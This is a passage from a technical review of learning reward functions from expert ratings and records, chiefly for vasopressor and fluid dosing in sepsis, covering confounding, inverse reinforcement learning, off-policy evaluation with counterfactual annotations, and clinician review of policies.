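If the options also include a setpoint C that everybody likes less than B, the 60 per cent rank them A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of the votes against B and 60 per cent against C, an average of 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions a known failing of Borda voting, that an option can beat every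 other one head to head and still lose. In this example, the failing produces the better setpoint only by luck. Researchers who decide which treatments or setpoints to show influence the goal, probably without meaning to.

Pooling does no harm if the disagreement is random and equally large for every option, but it causes problems when some people have much more at stake than others. If the 40 per cent lost only 0.5 points from A, the vote would still be 60 to 40, but A would now be better by 0.4 points on average. The votes are identical in both cases, so no fitting method can always recover the average from them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the same point about anonymous preferences.

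*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reaches a slightly more hopeful result, because it assumes that people choose less consistently when two options are nearly equal. If each occupant follows their own version of the preference formula, those who gain 1 point from A choose it 73 per cent of the time, and those who lose 5 points almost never do. A then gets 44 per cent of the votes and B wins. But if everyone is three times as decisive, A gets 57 per cent and wins again. The paper proves that the worst-case loss from the usual method grows with decisiveness, and that no method can avoid all loss if each person gives only one comparison.

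The practical remedy is to record who gave each rating. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's values. A hospital study with a dozen named clinicians could collect these, but a building that relies on anonymous phone votes could not. Even with names, a clinician who answers hesitantly looks the same as one who doesn't care much, so someone has to decide how to put the individual rewards on a common scale before averaging them.

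### The drug or the illness

Missing information is most dangerous when it influences both the treatment and the rating, a problem statisticians call confounding. A learned reward, like the hand-written ones, may then penalise vasopressors because the sickest patients get the most of them.

Suppose that 100 patients have identical measurements, but their doctors can see that half of them are severely ill. The drug makes no difference to the milder cases and helps the severe ones:

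| | Recovered with low dose | Recovered with high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Milder illness | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All patients | 41 of 50 (82%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

The high dose harms nobody here, but patients who received it recovered less often. A rater who scores each stay by its result will give these patients lower scores on average. To the program, the 100 patients are identical, so it will learn a lower reward for the high dose. Ratings of another 10,000 such patients would only increase its confidence in that lower reward.

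*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related problem with chatbots, where a user's aim affects both the question they type and the answer they prefer. In sepsis treatment, the doctor's unrecorded judgement affects the dose and predicts the score.

The patient's wishes can cause an error in the opposite direction. Under the CN-PR instructions, an explicit plan not to escalate treatment strongly favours a score of 3, even if the patient leaves hospital alive. Such patients may receive little vasopressor because they or their families declined it. If a reward is learned from data that omit this decision, it may wrongly link the low score to the low dose.

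Nobody has tested whether confounding distorted CN-PR, so the following is an argument rather than a finding. CN-PR's inputs include blood pressure, lactate and SOFA, so the fit can correct for the differences in illness that these capture. Any remaining confounding depends on why a doctor chose a higher dose for one of two patients with the same measurements.

CN-PR's reward surfaces give lower reward to higher doses at SOFA scores below 5. This could mean that these patients didn't need the drugs, or that they were deteriorating when doctors gave them high doses. SOFA itself adds three or four points for norepinephrine, so a patient who scores below 5 and receives a high dose either has almost no other organ failure or has only just started the drug. In the second case, the doctor has probably seen the patient deteriorate.

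The higher reward for moderate doses at scores above 15 is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the reward penalises the drugs at every severity, because that comparison is mostly extrapolation. The surfaces that Tan and colleagues call "counterfactual" show how the fitted reward changes with the dose when the measurements stay fixed, not what would have happened to the patient. The researchers acknowledge that confounding may remain in their evaluation of the policies, and the same caution should apply to the reward.

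A simulation could test this. Researchers would let unrecorded illness severity affect both the dose and the outcome, give the drug a known benefit, and check whether the fitted reward recovers that benefit. Hiding the outcome from raters should also weaken the link between illness and score.

### Inferring aims from what people did

In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for vasopressor doses from the records of 17,898 sepsis patients. They assumed that clinicians choose doses that nearly maximize some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that a neural network extracted from the records.

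Their program starts with a set of weights, finds the best policy for them, and estimates which features patients would accumulate under that policy. It then changes the weights so that the features accumulated under the clinicians' real decisions score higher than those under every policy tried so far, and repeats.

The inferred reward was higher for a large dose than for none when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or the platelet count was low. Clinical experts thought these patterns were sensible. The resulting policy chose the same dose level as the clinicians, out of five, 79 per cent of the time, compared with 39 and 36 per cent for two older methods. But the researchers had started from a network that simply imitated the clinicians, and it already matched them 80 per cent of the time. The results therefore show that the inferred reward is compatible with the clinicians' choices,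 but not that it reflects their goals.

The part of the reward that depends on platelet count probably describes which patients get vasopressors rather than what doctors hope the drugs will achieve. A low platelet count is a sign of severe sepsis, but vasopressors raise blood pressure and do nothing for platelets.

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to relax the assumption that all clinicians decide well. They inferred one reward from 6,224 sepsis patients and another from 4,488 patients with low blood pressure. For each stay, they calculated how far the expected reward of the chosen treatments fell below that of the best available ones. They then discarded the half of stays with the largest shortfalls and inferred each reward again from the rest. The new rewards are meant to describe the consensus without the mistakes.

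This replaces one assumption with another, namely that a clear consensus exists and that departures from it are errors. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' practice varies a great deal. The method would also discard a stay in which a doctor departed from the usual treatment for a reason the records don't show. The discarded stays were not significantly linked to death in hospital in either disease. The researchers reply, fairly, that death is only one outcome, but there is still little evidence that they removed bad decisions and not just unusual ones.

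The sepsis reward is also hard to accept as a description of what doctors want. In the 25 patient states with the highest rewards, the air supply averaged 97 per cent oxygen before the pruning and 100 per cent after it. Pure oxygen is a treatment for very sick patients, and doctors do not regard needing it as a good result. The method may give high rewards to states that patients in the records often passed through, whether or not anybody wanted them there. The way the researchers filled in missing measurements could be another cause.

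They also asked who would benefit if treatment followed the inferred consensus. For low blood pressure, the gain was larger for Black patients than for White patients, and it also varied with insurance and marital status. For sepsis they found no significant differences. (The paper's introduction attributes the differences to sepsis, but its results and discussion attribute them to low blood pressure.)

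A 2022 project, *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to look for differences in treatment by gender and by race and ethnicity in two large collections of records, one from 12 New England hospitals. The plan was to infer a reward, learn the clinicians' policy, and compare policies across these groups. The abstract gives no results. Any such comparison has to assume that the groups don't differ in ways that doctors saw but the records omit. Otherwise, a difference in treatment could reflect a difference in illness, or a difference in illness could hide a real disparity.

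In *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy*, Mowbray, Smith and colleagues (2021) propose inferring a reward for process control from plant records. They argue that operators make manual adjustments they cannot quantify, and that the records could reveal the aims behind these adjustments. However, their test used data from standard automatic controllers instead of operators. The controllers' task was to bring the temperature and concentration of a simulated stirred tank to new targets.

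With a well-tuned controller, the inferred reward gave positive weight to being close to each target. The second controller was sluggish, and in many of its runs the tank never reached the targets. For this controller, the inferred weights on closeness were negative, −0.26 for concentration and −0.18 for temperature. The reward still penalised accumulated error, but the method had inferred a goal from part of the controller's poor performance. Mowbray and colleagues also attribute this to the method's assumption that the behaviour it observes is roughly optimal. They solved the problem by using the inferred policy only as a starting point and training it further on a hand-written reward for reaching the targets. This works when the engineers already know the goal, but then they have little need to infer it.

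Rewards inferred from behaviour are also particularly unreliable in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on the next state, the data leave it essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one. Engineers who replace a plant's heat exchanger may therefore have to infer the reward again.

### Asking for more than one overall rating

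Researchers could ask clinicians to score survival, organ recovery and the burden of treatment separately. They could then see whether two clinicians disagree about what happened to the patient or about how much each aim matters, which they can't tell from a single overall score.

The best evidence that mixing aims causes trouble comes from research on chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They fitted a model that gives each answer an average value and a spread, where a wide spread means that the ratings depend on information the model isn't given. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% when the two were pooled without labels.

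On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward fitted to the pooled ratings put the harmful answer above the safe one in 25 per cent of cases. A reward fitted only to the harmlessness ratings did so in 4 per cent, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. Someone therefore still has to combine the separate scores, though having them makes the balance between the aims a number that people can see and dispute.

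When nobody has recorded which aim a rater had in mind, the spread can serve as a warning. The researchers cut the 25 per cent to 13 by judging each answer by the low end of its range of values, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. In sepsis, researchers could use a wide spread to choose which treatments to discuss with the clinicians. Using it to choose doses would be riskier, because a chatbot can nearly always decline to answer, but a patient in shock may have no uncontroversial treatment. Avoiding every disputed dose could then mean withholding the one that works.

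There is less evidence that stated reasons help. The off-road driving study collected reasons along with choices but did not test what the reasons added. CN-PR's instructions allow the language model to name at most one dominant factor for each score, and the fitting does not use it. Letting the model list several factors and score each one would take very little extra effort. Human experts' reasons reveal only what the experts can put into words, and the expert who tuned the block-pushing robot had never thought to mention late corrections.

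Explicit limits suit requirements that experts can state exactly. The clearest example is the biomass limit in the penicillin reactor. The learned reward represented this limit poorly, but a controller given it as a constraint never violated it. A patient's refusal of further treatment could be handled the same way. If the records showed the refusal, the program could rule out the refused treatments for that patient instead of guessing from a low score why the doctors had withheld them.

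Researchers can also vary the conditions under which they collect ratings. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each leaves different aspects of the objective undetermined. They note that within a single environment most sources leave similar aspects undetermined, so ratings from several environments may help more than another kind of rating from the same one. In the office, a week of votes with a humidifier running would have shown whether people minded the heat or the dry air. For sepsis, the nearest equivalent might be to rate stays from hospitals that start vasopressors at different points, so that similar patients receive different doses because of local habit rather than because one looked worse.

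## Testing a learned goal on past records

Researchers can ask three questions about a learned goal: whether the reward predicts ratings that were not used to fit it, whether a policy trained on that reward earns a high total of it, and whether patients or industrial plants are better off under that policy. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, the robots that Tien and colleagues simulated often failed with learned rewards that predicted new preferences well. A high total reward can be even less reassuring, because the policy search favors actions that the reward overrates as well as actions that it correctly rates highly.

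Engineers with a good simulator can run the new policy in it and measure how much penicillin is produced or how much electricity is used, but sepsis researchers usually have only the records of past patients, whose doctors chose the treatments. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how well a different policy would have done.

### Reweighting the records

The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the new policy would have chosen. The researcher multiplies each patient's outcome by

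w = (chance that the new policy chooses this treatment) / (chance that the clinicians chose it)

and averages the results. Suppose that 100 similar patients each needed one decision, a low dose or a high one:

| Dose | Patients | Survivors | Clinicians' share | New policy's share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 60 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| High | 20 | 18 | 20% | 60% | 3 |

The weighted average is (60 × 0.5 + 18 × 3)/100 = 0.84, so an estimated 84 per cent of patients would survive under the new policy, compared with the 78 per cent who did survive. This assumes that the doctors did not choose the dose for reasons missing from the records. If they did, the confounding that can distort a learned reward will also distort the evaluation.

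If only one of the 100 patients received the high dose, that patient's weight is 0.6/0.01 = 60. If three-quarters of the others survived, the estimate is about 90 per cent if this patient lived and about 30 per cent if the patient died. If nobody received the high dose, the estimate is always about 30 per cent, because the 60 per cent of patients to whom the new policy would give it add nothing to the sum, as though they had all died. The method therefore works worst for the policies that depart most from current practice, which are the ones that most need testing.

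Long stays make this much worse, because the weights of successive decisions multiply. If a policy always picks a single dose, a stay has zero weight from the first step where the doctor chose a different one. If the policy and the doctors agreed half the time, independently at each step, only one stay in 262,144 would match through all eighteen decisions, and CN-PR's dataset has about a tenth that many stays. Real agreement comes in runs, so the true figure would be less extreme. A learned reward also helps a little, because it scores every step, and the early steps need only a few matching doses to count.

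In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) measured the loss in a simulated version of sepsis treatment. With records of 1,000 simulated patients, the average effective sample size was 77, so the weighted records were about as informative as records of 77 patients treated under the new policy.

### Rewards with no common scale

Policies trained on different rewards are also hard to compare. The NEWS2 reward that Tan and colleagues used is never above zero, so the best possible total is zero, while the CN-PR reward can reach 1 at every step. A total of −3 under NEWS2 and +5 under CN-PR therefore doesn't show which policy's patients would do better. Rescaling the totals wouldn't help much, because each policy would tend to score higher than the other on the reward it was trained on.

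Tan and colleagues say they did not use off-policy evaluation because such comparisons are "ill-posed". But their argument only rules out scoring each policy by its own reward. Importance sampling could estimate one shared outcome, such as survival or support-free days, under every policy. Those estimates would be comparable, though perhaps too noisy to be useful.

### Distance from the recommended dose

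What Tan and colleagues did instead was to ask whether patients fared better when their doctors' doses happened to be close to a policy's recommendations. They numbered each drug's five dose levels from 0 to 4 and calculated at every step

distance = √((difference in fluid level)² + (difference in vasopressor level)²)

If the policy recommends level 1 for fluids and 0 for vasopressors and the doctor gives level 4 of both, the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. They averaged this over the stay and fitted

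outcome = β₀ + β₁ · (average distance) + adjustments

The adjustments allow for age, other illnesses and several measures of how sick the patient was at the start. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance. For death, this is a change in the log-odds.

| Outcome | CN-PR | Survival only | SOFA-lactate | NEWS2 | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
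| Death (log odds) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Support-free days | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | 7.79 | 5.12 | 5.35 | 6.46 | −4.17 |
| Discharge score (0 to 7) | −0.47 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Fluid dose (ml) | 60.7 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 32.0 | 14.5 |
| Vasopressor dose (µg) | 4.86 | 3.57 | 3.80 | 1.83 | 0.90 |

A coefficient of 0.48 means that the odds of death were 62 per cent higher for each standard deviation of distance from the CN-PR policy. The figure for the survival-only policy is 65 per cent, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Distance from CN-PR has the strongest links to the other five outcomes. Patients whose doses were further from CN-PR's had fewer support-free days, stayed in shock longer and received more of both drugs. Tan and colleagues think this suggests that the policy achieves good outcomes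 with less treatment, but they stress that the analysis shows associations, not causes.

The researchers included the random policy, which picks each of the 25 joint doses with equal probability, to check that such links don't appear for just any policy. They describe its links as weak or inconsistent. That is true for death, but its coefficients for the other five outcomes are all statistically significant. For shock, the coefficient is more than half the size of CN-PR's and has the opposite sign, so patients whose treatment was further from random dosing came out of shock sooner.

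A random policy ignores the patient, so it should not predict recovery. The apparent link probably comes from how the distance between doses is calculated. For a single drug, level 0 is on average 2 levels away from a randomly chosen dose, whereas level 2 is only 1.2 levels away. The doses of untreated patients were therefore far from those of the random policy, and these patients were mostly the healthier ones.

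### How much of the link is arithmetic?

The same thing can happen with a policy that recommends low doses. Take three patients with the same measurements who received vasopressors at levels 0, 2 and 4. If a policy recommends level 0 for all of them, the distances between the recommended and actual levels are 0, 2 and 4, which rise in step with the dose. If it recommends level 2, the distances are 2, 0 and 2, which have no linear relationship with the dose. Distance from a low-dose policy will therefore rise steeply with treatment burden, whether or not low doses help patients.

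CN-PR's policy is less extreme, mostly recommending minimal treatment for patients with a SOFA score below 8 and moderate fluids with some vasopressors for sicker ones. But according to Tan and colleagues, the outcome-based rewards led to more aggressive policies, which would give those policies weaker links with dose. CN-PR's fluid coefficient of 61 millilitres, against 17 or 18 for the outcome-based rewards, may largely reflect that its policy recommends less treatment.

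Support-free days and the time until shock resolved have the same problem, because both count vasopressor use against the patient. Heavy use increases the distance from a low-dose policy and, by definition, worsens both outcomes. Doctors also raise doses when a patient deteriorates, and adjusting for the patient's condition at the start cannot correct for later deterioration.

Neither death nor the discharge score includes the dose in this way. CN-PR does better than NEWS2 on death, but no better than the survival-only and SOFA-lactate rewards. It has a modest lead over the SOFA-lactate policy on the discharge score, but the margins of error overlap, and the ratings came from a language model whose input included where each patient went. The evidence that CN-PR's policy is better for patients is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

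Two simple checks would help, but Tan and colleagues report neither. They could add a policy that never recommends either drug. If its coefficients were as large as CN-PR's, the regression would be no evidence for CN-PR. They could also separate patients who received more than the policy recommended from those who received less. If both groups did worse than patients whose doses matched, low doses alone could not explain the difference.

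They repeated the analysis on the 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They kept the reward learned in Boston but trained new policies on the Dutch records, so this tests whether the goal transfers, not whether the Boston policy does. The coefficient for death was 0.54 for CN-PR, 0.58 for survival only and 0.60 for SOFA-lactate. An increase of one standard deviation in distance from the CN-PR policy was associated with 0.59 fewer support-free days and 5.6 more hours in shock, compared with 0.52 fewer days and 4.4 more hours for the survival-only policy.

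These results broadly agree with those from Boston, so chance or a peculiarity of one hospital is an unlikely explanation. However, a flaw in the distance measure would affect both sets of results. The random policy was again significantly linked to shock (−3.3 hours), and this time also to death (0.24).

### Asking what another dose would have done

When the records contain too few examples of a treatment, experts may be able to supply the missing information. For example, a clinician can look at a patient who received a low dose and estimate what would have happened with a high one. Researchers call this estimate a counterfactual annotation, and it is a forecast rather than a rating.

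Tang and Wiens show that simply adding such forecasts to the records gives wrong answers, even if every forecast is correct. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient. Whatever the treatment, the first kind always recovers, with a reward of 1, and the second never does, with a reward of 0. Every policy is then worth 1/2. The records hold one patient of each kind, both given treatment A. An expert correctly predicts that the first patient would also have recovered on treatment B.

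Now consider a new policy that gives B to the first kind of patient and A to the second. A researcher who adds the forecast as a third record will see that the first kind received A half the time and B half the time. Importance sampling gives

(0/0.5 × 1 + 1/0.5 × 1 + 1/1 × 0) / 3 = 2/3

The estimate is too high because two of the three records now describe the kind of patient who always recovers. The forecast was right, but adding it changed the mix of patients.

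The remedy is to let the real record and its forecast share the weight of one patient. If the record gets a share α and the forecast gets 1 − α, the chances of seeing A and B for the first kind of patient are also α and 1 − α. That patient then contributes

α × (0/α) × 1 + (1 − α) × (1/(1 − α)) × 1 = 1

The second patient contributes 0, and the average is 1/2 as it should be. When experts have annotated every untaken treatment and all treatments get equal shares, the estimate for each patient takes a simple form:

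π(a) · r + Σ π(b) · g(b)

Here π is the new policy's probability of choosing a treatment, a is the treatment given, r is its observed reward, and g(b) is the forecast for each other treatment b. Tang and Wiens prove that the result is right on average if the forecasts are right on average.

The expert's task is much harder when treatment lasts several days, because the forecast has to cover the total reward for the rest of the stay, assuming that the patient receives the untaken dose now and the new policy's doses afterwards. Few clinicians could predict how an unfamiliar policy would behave. They could more plausibly assume ordinary care after the one changed dose. Tang and Wiens also tested this version, with and without a statistical correction for the difference between ordinary care and the new policy. The table gives averages over 50 simulated datasets, with rewards between −1 and 1.

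| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation with the true order of policies | Correct on whether a policy beats current practice | Worse policies judged at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% | 33.7% |
| Annotations added as new records | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% | 11.6% |
| Shared weights, ideal forecasts | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared weights, ordinary care assumed | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
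| Shared weights, ordinary care assumed, corrected | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% | 4.2% |

Adding annotations as new records was of little use. It approved few bad policies, but only because it also rejected 78 per cent of the good ones. With shared weights, the more realistic forecasts still ranked the policies well. Without correction, however, these forecasts approved more than a fifth of the policies that were worse than current practice, which is more dangerous in a hospital than rejecting good ones.

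Tang and Wiens took every forecast from the simulator rather than from clinicians, because they wanted to understand the method before paying for a study with people. Such a study would need 432 forecasts for a single three-day stay, because 24 of the 25 possible doses go untaken at each step. The researchers suggest collecting some of the forecasts and fitting a model to supply the rest, which worked well in the simulation.

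A learned goal raises a further problem that the simulation avoids. The forecasts have to be in units of the reward, and doctors don't think in units of the CN-PR reward. Researchers would have to either ask doctors for measurements they can predict, such as blood pressure and lactate four hours later, and feed the answers into the reward function, or evaluate the policy on a plain clinical outcome instead of the learned reward.

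Unlike doctors asked to comment on a policy's recommendations, annotators using this approach needn't see the policy, so seeing it can't bias their forecasts in its favour. The advice in the radiation-dosing study seems to have had that kind of effect.

### When the forecasts are wrong

Doctors can be systematically wrong about a drug they rarely use. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, studied where to put forecasts of unknown quality so that they do the least damage. They started from the doubly robust estimator, which combines importance sampling with an outcome model, a formula fitted to predict the reward of each treatment. For each patient it calculates

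(predicted reward under the new policy) + w · (observed reward − predicted reward for the treatment given)

The outcome model makes a first estimate, and the real records are then used to correct it. Annotations can go into the outcome model, the correction, or both.

The example of the 100 patients who received low or high doses shows why the choice matters. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients survive on the high dose but experts expect only 60 per cent to, and that the experts correctly expect 75 per cent to survive on the low dose. If the outcome model's predictions match the experts', its first estimate is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.66. The 20 patients who got the high dose each have a weight of 3, and their survival rate was 0.30 higher than predicted, which adds 20 × 3 × 0.30/100 = 0.18. The result is 0.84, the same as importance sampling gave without experts.

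If the researchers instead treat the forecasts as observed outcomes, with equal shares, the estimate is 0.70, which is worse than the correct estimate they had without the annotations.

Mandyam and colleagues prove in general that the estimate is right on average, however biased the forecasts are, as long as the forecasts go only into the outcome model. If they go into the correction, their bias carries over into the estimate. The proof requires that clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the new policy might choose, and that researchers know how likely they were to give it. With hospital records, researchers rarely know these probabilities and have to estimate them.

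The first condition is the bigger problem, because experts are needed most where there are no records. If none of the 100 patients had received the high dose, there would be no data to correct the outcome model, and the estimate would stay at the experts' 0.66. That is closer to the truth than the 0.30 from importance sampling, but it is only the experts' opinion. If one patient had received the high dose, the estimate would still be either about 0.90 or about 0.30, depending on that patient's outcome. Good forecasts reduce the error from a poor outcome model, but they can't remove the chance variation that comes from giving one patient's outcome so much weight.

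Putting annotations only into the outcome model was also the safest choice in the experiments. In a simulator of phone prompts to exercise, the error of the other versions grew as the annotations became more biased, while random noise in the annotations had little effect. The researchers then tested the methods on hospital records of potassium infusions, using the records of patients without kidney disease as the past data and the dosing of patients with kidney disease as the new policy. With 100 annotations, the outcome-model version had the smallest error of the methods compared, and Tang and Wiens's version of importance sampling had the largest.

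Again, the annotations came from formulas in the simulators and from OpenAI's language model o1 for the potassium records, not from people. The experiments also covered only single decisions, not sequences. In the potassium test, the "true" value of the new policy was the average result among patients with kidney disease. Their kidneys clear potassium poorly, which weakens the test because the average reflects the patients as well as the doses.

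### How many forecasts, and from whom?

In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used language models as the annotators. Five models predicted a patient's potassium or sodium level after a dose the patient had not received, and a fixed formula turned the prediction into a reward. The annotations helped more when the old and new doses overlapped less. When the records came from patients on low doses and the new policy from patients on high ones, the best annotations reduced the error by 83 per cent for potassium and 49 per cent for sodium. When the split was between women and men, whose doses were almost the same, there was little error to remove.

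The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. By then, every dose was about equally well represented. *APRIL* describes the two earlier methods as relying on human experts, which was their intended use, but no expert supplied a forecast in either set of experiments. A potassium level three hours after an infusion is also far easier to predict than the course of septic shock.

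Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when one more forecast is worth having, assuming that it goes only into the outcome model. Considering one treatment by itself, the first annotation does no harm if

b² ≤ (1 − p) · (σ² · (n + 1)/n − Δ)

Here b is the annotator's average error, p is the share of similar patients who received the treatment, n is the number of them in the records, σ² is the variance of real outcomes, and Δ is any extra variance in the annotations. For the high dose in the earlier example, p is 0.2, n is 20 and σ² is 0.09. If Δ is zero, the annotator can be wrong by up to 27 percentage points, so the experts who were wrong by 30 points should not have been asked. With one recorded patient out of 100, the annotator could be wrong by up to 42 points.

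Biased forecasts can also improve the evaluation at first, then make it worse as more are added. If the experts in this example are wrong by 10 points, the same analysis suggests that about four annotations for the high dose would be best and a dozen would be worse than none. The estimate remains right on average, but it becomes less stable as the outcome model drifts towards the experts' error. A hospital that collected as many opinions as it could afford might therefore get a worse evaluation than one that stopped early.

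Xiang and colleagues used a method for dividing a fixed budget among annotators, which reduced the squared error by 21 per cent in a synthetic clinical test and 11 per cent in a test based on school exercises. They simulated the annotators in the clinical test using random numbers with a chosen bias, and used three language models as annotators in the other. They leave tests with human annotators to future work.

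All of these calculations depend on the size of the annotator's error, which none of the four studies measured for clinicians. *APRIL* checked its language models by having them predict the result of the dose a patient received and comparing the prediction with the record. Researchers could measure part of the clinicians' error with little effort by asking them to make the same kind of prediction with the outcome hidden, perhaps in the same session in which they rate treatments.

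Checking the forecasts against past records would matter most if the same doctors supplied both the ratings and the forecasts. A drug they overrate would get a high learned reward and then a favourable evaluation, and the two would appear to confirm each other. But if no doctor has given a particular dose, there is no record to compare with the forecast.

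## Expert review of finished policies, and trials in live use

Estimating a policy's performance from past records gives a single number, which can look good even if some of the policy's recommendations make no medical sense. Clinicians can look for such faults by reading what the policy would do for particular patients, rating its recommendations, or working with it on realistic cases. The next step is a trial in a real hospital, plant or building, and industry is much further along with such trials than medicine.

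### Reading simulated patients beside real ones

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined a copy of the AI Clinician that they had rebuilt from 20,090 intensive care stays. Komorowski and colleagues had trained the original sepsis policy to maximise survival. The copy includes a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state after a given dose. Starting from a real patient's state, the program draws a dose from the policy and a next state from the transition model. It repeats this until the simulated patient survives or dies, or 20 four-hour steps have passed. A clinician then reads several simulated courses beside the patient's real measurements and the doctors' notes.

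Reading notes is slow, so the researchers used two rules to pick cases likely to reveal faults. One finds states in which the policy recommends much more aggressive treatment than usual, at doses that doctors chose at most 1 per cent of the time. The other finds patients who fare much better in the simulation than they did in reality.

The first rule selected a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her state 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose. According to her notes, she had shown signs of fluid in the lungs, her doctors were gently removing fluid, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor. Her simulated blood pressure barely changed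 after the dose, although the real drug acts within half an hour.

The second rule identified a man who had collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. He was alive after ninety days in all five simulations, although fluids and vasopressors do not treat cancer. In reality, he, his family and his doctors later chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The simulations did not account for his cancer, and the policy did not include comfort as a goal. Ji and colleagues suggest that his doctors may already have had comfort in mind while the policy was designed to maximise his survival.

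The researchers then counted how often each oddity occurred across the whole dataset, since two cases picked because they looked wrong can't show how common a fault is.

The early departures came from the way the AI Clinician's designers prepared the data. They cut every stay off at 20 steps and treated it as ending there, even if the patient was still in intensive care. The transition model does not track elapsed time, so it spreads these artificial endings over all the earlier steps, and a critically ill patient has some chance of "leaving" at any step. Simulated stays were too short even when the program used the doctors' own doses, which shows that the policy did not cause the problem.

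The high vasopressor doses seem to be linked to small samples. In the bypass patient's state, all six patients who had received the recommended dose survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92 per cent) who received the usual treatment. The program ranked six out of six as the better result. But if the true survival rate were 92 per cent with either treatment, all six patients would survive about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers found the same pattern in the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended dose, an average of 6.4 times per state. Doctors' most common choice involved no vasopressor in 99 of these states, yet the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87, including large doses in 49.

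The third oddity was discharge while still on vasopressors, which happened in 4.9 per cent of the real stays that ended in discharge and survival but in 52.8 per cent of the simulated ones. Each step records only the highest dose in four hours, so a patient who came off the drug in the first hour and left in the fourth appears to have left while receiving it. The program then treated this quirk of the records as a good way to reach the +100 for survival.

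A reward learned from ratings would probably not have prevented any of these three faults, because they come from the time steps, the cut-off and the sample sizes. Conservative Q-learning, which Tan and colleagues used for the CN-PR policy, does discourage rare doses. But it doesn't produce a transition model, so researchers would have to fit one before clinicians could read simulated courses under that policy. The clinicians would then have to work out whether an odd result came from the policy or the simulator.

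### Blinded ratings of Delphi

Doctors can also score a policy's recommendations directly. In *Delphi* (AAAI 2026), Tao, Qin and colleagues had doctors do this for a sepsis policy that combines a neural network with if-then rules. Some rules come from clinical guidelines and others from patterns in past treatment. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes an explanation of each recommendation.

Eight intensive care physicians of varying seniority rated Delphi's recommendations and the treatment that doctors had given the same patients. The researchers say the evaluation was blinded and covered 50 patients, with ratings on seven-point scales at each time step.

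| What the physicians judged | Delphi | Treatment actually given |
|---|---|---|
| Would adopt it | 83.75% | 78.00% |
| Understandability | 5.40 | 4.96 |
| Trust | 5.20 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| Satisfaction | 5.03 | 4.60 |
| Effectiveness | 4.90 | 4.50 |

(The last two figures for the real treatment follow from the percentage gains that the paper reports.)

Delphi did better on every measure, but by less than half a point each time. The paper's main text gives no significance tests and no measure of how much the eight physicians agreed. If each physician gave one verdict per patient, the gap in adoption is 23 verdicts out of 400. Those verdicts are not independent, because they come from the same eight people. The sample size is also unclear, since the results chart's caption mentions 10 treatments.

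The blinding may not have been very effective. Physicians spent an average of 12.1 seconds on each of Delphi's suggestions and 4.18 seconds on each real treatment. Tao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Delphi prompts reflection. A simpler explanation is that Delphi's suggestions came with more text. If the real treatments had no written justification, physicians could easily have guessed which was which. Twelve seconds is also very little time to judge a dose for a patient in septic shock.

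In a second blinded test with 30 items, the physicians compared Delphi with an ordinary reinforcement learning policy that gave no explanations. Delphi scored 0.2 or 0.3 points higher on each of five scales. Delphi recommended different doses and also explained them, so the test can't show whether the physicians preferred its doses, its explanations or both. Showing them Delphi's doses with and without the explanations would have settled this.

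The physicians' reasons for refusing Delphi's advice are probably the most useful result. They said the advice left out key factors (30 per cent), was too simple (25 per cent), was not explained clearly enough (20 per cent), conflicted with their own experience (15 per cent) or seemed unsafe (10 per cent).

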